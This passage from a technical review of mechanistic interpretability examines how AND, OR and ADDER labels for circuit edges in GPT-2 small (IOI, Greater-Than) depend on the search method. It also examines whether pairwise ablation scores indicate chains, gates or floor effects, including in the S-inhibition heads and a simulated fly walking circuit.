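Chen and colleagues made the most systematic attempt to label such structures. Their rule labels an edge AND if only noising finds it, OR if only denoising does, and ADDER (additive) if both do. They applied the rule to three kinds of circuit search: ACDC, which tests edges one after another and permanently removes those that hardly matter; EAP, which estimates every edge's effect from gradients; and EdgePruning, which learns which edges to keep. The tasks were IOI, Greater-Than and a grammatical agreement task,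 all in GPT-2 small.

In a removal test on IOI, repeated 30 times for each receiving component, cutting a second AND edge did little further damage. This design rules out a chain between the two senders, A and B, because cutting the edge from A to the receiver doesn't change B's input. It doesn't rule out a floor, because if the first cut had already reduced performance to its minimum, the second couldn't reduce it further.

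Chen and colleagues also built a one-layer transformer with two heads and known gates. For the AND gate, each head outputs 1 and the next unit computes max(0, x − 1) from their sum x. This is the same floor as in the examples above, apart from the factor of 3. The gate needs both heads, but a half-strength ablation of both would give a score of zero, and one head with double the output could replace both. The toy model therefore tests whether the search methods can find a thresholded sum, but not whether they can distinguish one from a unit that combines two kinds of information.

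The toy results also show that the labelling rule can mislabel an input to an AND gate. Under noising, all three methods correctly found both inputs to the gate. Under denoising, EAP found neither, but ACDC and EdgePruning each found one. ACDC does this because it leaves the first input restored after restoring it has no effect, so restoring the second input completes the gate. With either method, the rule then labels one input AND and the other ADDER. Only EAP gives both inputs the right label, but Chen and colleagues used ACDC when they compared labels with the known functions of IOI heads.

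Gates further along the network cause another kind of error. Suppose A is the only input to B, and the output needs both B and C. Restoring the edge from A to B in a corrupted run does nothing, because C is still corrupted. Only noising finds this edge, so the edge gets the label AND even though B has just one input. Chen and colleagues avoid this case by assuming that the receiver connects directly to the output, which is false for most edges in the IOI circuit.

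Noising and denoising both detect every edge in a pure chain, so the rule classifies these edges as ADDER. This fits the paper's definition, which allows an ADDER gate to have a single sender. Heimersheim and Nanda instead count serially dependent components as AND structures.

The share of edges with each label depends heavily on the search method. ACDC found nearly equal numbers of AND, OR and ADDER edges, while EdgePruning found far more ADDER edges than AND or OR edges. A statement such as "a third of this circuit's edges are AND edges" therefore partly reflects the search method.

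The combined method has a clearer advantage in consistency. Chen and colleagues ran each search with 30 random seeds and counted how many edges differed between the resulting circuits. For IOI circuits of 1,000 edges, the average difference was larger with noising alone than with both interventions, by 22 edges for ACDC, 5 for EAP and 90 for EdgePruning. This makes sense if noising keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate. However, the combined circuits reproduced the model's behaviour about as well as those from noising alone, and Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the method's practical benefit hard to demonstrate.

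### Checks against known wiring

Later work has adopted these labels faster than it has tested them. *CLUE* (2025), on making language models forget selected material, and *Navigating by Old Maps* (2026), on changes to models after their initial training, both use the AND, OR and ADDER scheme and justify it by theoretical analysis of noising and denoising.

Benchmarks with known circuits give indirect evidence of how often the labels might be wrong. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) compared three search methods, including EAP, on 16 synthetic transformers with known edges. Missed edges made up 72% to 81% of the errors, depending on the method. Missed edges are the more harmful kind of error for gate labels, because the labels come from comparing two lists of edges. If noising and denoising each missed a random 20% of the truly additive edges, the rule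 would label 64% of them correctly, mislabel 16% as AND and 16% as OR, and lose the remaining 4%.

Aghilar and colleagues checked their synergy measure on small networks trained on known rules. For a rule with eight inputs, the estimated synergy of input pairs correlated at 0.91 with the true values. Inputs can't feed one another, so the test didn't show whether the measure can distinguish a chain from a joint gate.

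A brain simulation comes closer to testing a circuit with known wiring. In *ApproxBrain*, Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied a simulated walking circuit built from a map of a fly's neurons and their connections. Earlier work had reduced the full model from 4,604 neurons to 148, only three of which are interneurons (neurons between the input and the motor neurons). Removing interneurons 277 and 617 together gave an excess damage of −0.89, or an interaction score of +0.89, on a scale where complete loss of the walking rhythm is close to 1. Mahdavi and colleagues say this is consistent with a serial pathway but doesn't establish one, and they have no independent evidence that the two cells are connected.

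Their other results make a floor just as plausible. In the 148-neuron circuit, removing any one, any two or all three of the interneurons causes a degradation of 0.912. With an initial degradation of 0.017, every pair has a score of 0.912 + 0.912 − 0.912 − 0.017, or about +0.9. The third interneuron, 1167, therefore has the same shortfall with each of the other two as they have with each other. A floor would produce this pattern, but so would a gate or chain that needs all three neurons.

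The paper reports much smaller scores, +0.06 to +0.10, for the two pairs that include 1167. One explanation is that neuron 86 can partly replace 1167, since these measurements left the rest of the 4,604-neuron model intact. Mahdavi and colleagues also scored 24 random pairs and found exactly zero for each. That rules out a general tendency towards positive scores but not a floor effect, because removing neurons that do nothing never brings the behaviour near its floor. Partly silencing 277 and 617 would be a better test, as would blocking only the synapses between them, if the wiring map shows any.

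### The S-inhibition heads

For the IOI circuit, evidence of how the heads connect came before the interaction scores. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output and found four heads, the S-inhibition heads, that strongly affect the name movers' queries, the vectors that help determine where a head attends. Corrupting these four paths made the name movers attend more to the first "John". They then patched the paths into the S-inhibition heads' values, the information that those heads copy, and found that it came from duplicate-token and induction heads.

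They also tested what the senders provide by replacing the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads with outputs from sentences that gave a different position for the repeated name. The logit difference fell at least 88% as much as when they patched the S-inhibition heads themselves. Changing the name but keeping its position had less than 8% of that effect. The chain therefore mainly carries the position of the first "John", not the name.

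These experiments show that the groups form a chain, but not how the heads encode the position. Wang and colleagues list several checks they didn't have time to run, including one of whether the duplicate-token heads copy information from the positional part of the input.

The scores for all 36 pairs of an S-inhibition head and an earlier head are positive, which agrees with this wiring. A floor on the logit difference can't explain these scores. Ablating heads 8.6 and 5.5 together lowers the logit difference by 1.214 + 1.082 − 0.503 = 1.79, about half its normal value of 3.56. The logit difference can also go well below zero, since ablating the whole circuit lowers it by 4.75.

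The size of the scores is also hard to reconcile with a general floor, which should produce a larger shortfall for more damaging heads. Ablating duplicate-token head 3.0 does more damage than ablating induction head 6.9 (0.544 against 0.443), but head 3.0 has a smaller score with head 8.6 (0.167 against 0.295). Ablating either head 3.0 or head 5.5 also does considerable damage, but neither head depends on the other. Their score in Aghilar and colleagues' experiment is negative in every context, whereas a floor would make it positive. An individual name mover could still have a floor, since its attention to "Mary" can't fall below zero.

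We can also use the 36 scores to estimate how much of each earlier head's effect depends on the S-inhibition heads. If a head acts only through these four heads, and their contributions add, its four scores should sum to its whole effect. For head 5.5, the scores sum to 0.067 + 0.240 + 0.503 + 0.203 = 1.013, and its effect is 1.082. For eight of the nine earlier heads, the sum is between 81% and 117% of the head's effect. The exception is induction head 5.8, whose scores sum to more than twice its small effect of 0.106, so the contributions don't add in every case.

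The match suggests that nearly all of the earlier heads' influence depends on the S-inhibition heads, but it doesn't show the route. The sums could be the same if the name movers read the position signal directly from head 5.5 and also depended on the S-inhibition heads' output. The 36 scores and the order of the layers alone can't rule out such a joint gate. Wang and colleagues' path patching is the reason to prefer a chain.

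Denoising can have little effect even if the chain is real. Restoring a single S-inhibition head's output in a prompt with three unrelated names changes the logit difference by only −0.02 to +0.25, even though the saved output already includes what the earlier heads supplied. This is probably because the name movers, which come later, need both a signal about which position to avoid and the names "Mary" and "John" in the text. With unrelated names, they avoid the right position but have neither name to copy. A corrupted prompt that keeps both names and changes only which one repeats would be a fairer test.

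Chen and colleagues' labels partly support this account. Several induction heads feed each S-inhibition head through OR edges, as we would expect if they supply the same position signal. The OR edges are compatible with the positive scores between induction and S-inhibition heads, because an OR label describes the relation between two senders, while these scores are for a sender and its receiver.

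Another of their labels, an AND circuit in which induction heads need both duplicate-token and previous-token heads, is harder to accept. Wang and colleagues traced the induction heads' keys, which determine where those heads look, to previous-token heads alone, and treated the duplicate-token heads as a separate route. We would also expect a positive score between heads 5.5 and 3.0 if 5.5 needed 3.0, but the score they report is negative.

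For individual pairs, the evidence for a chain is still indirect. Wang and colleagues patched paths from each earlier head to the S-inhibition heads as a group, while Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured pairs without separating the paths. A researcher could apply the freezing test used for backups to heads 5.5 and 8.6. If freezing head 8.6's output reduced their score of +0.503 to zero, the score would come entirely from the change in that output. Cutting only the direct path from head 5.5 to head 8.6 would then show whether the signal travels directly or through heads in between.
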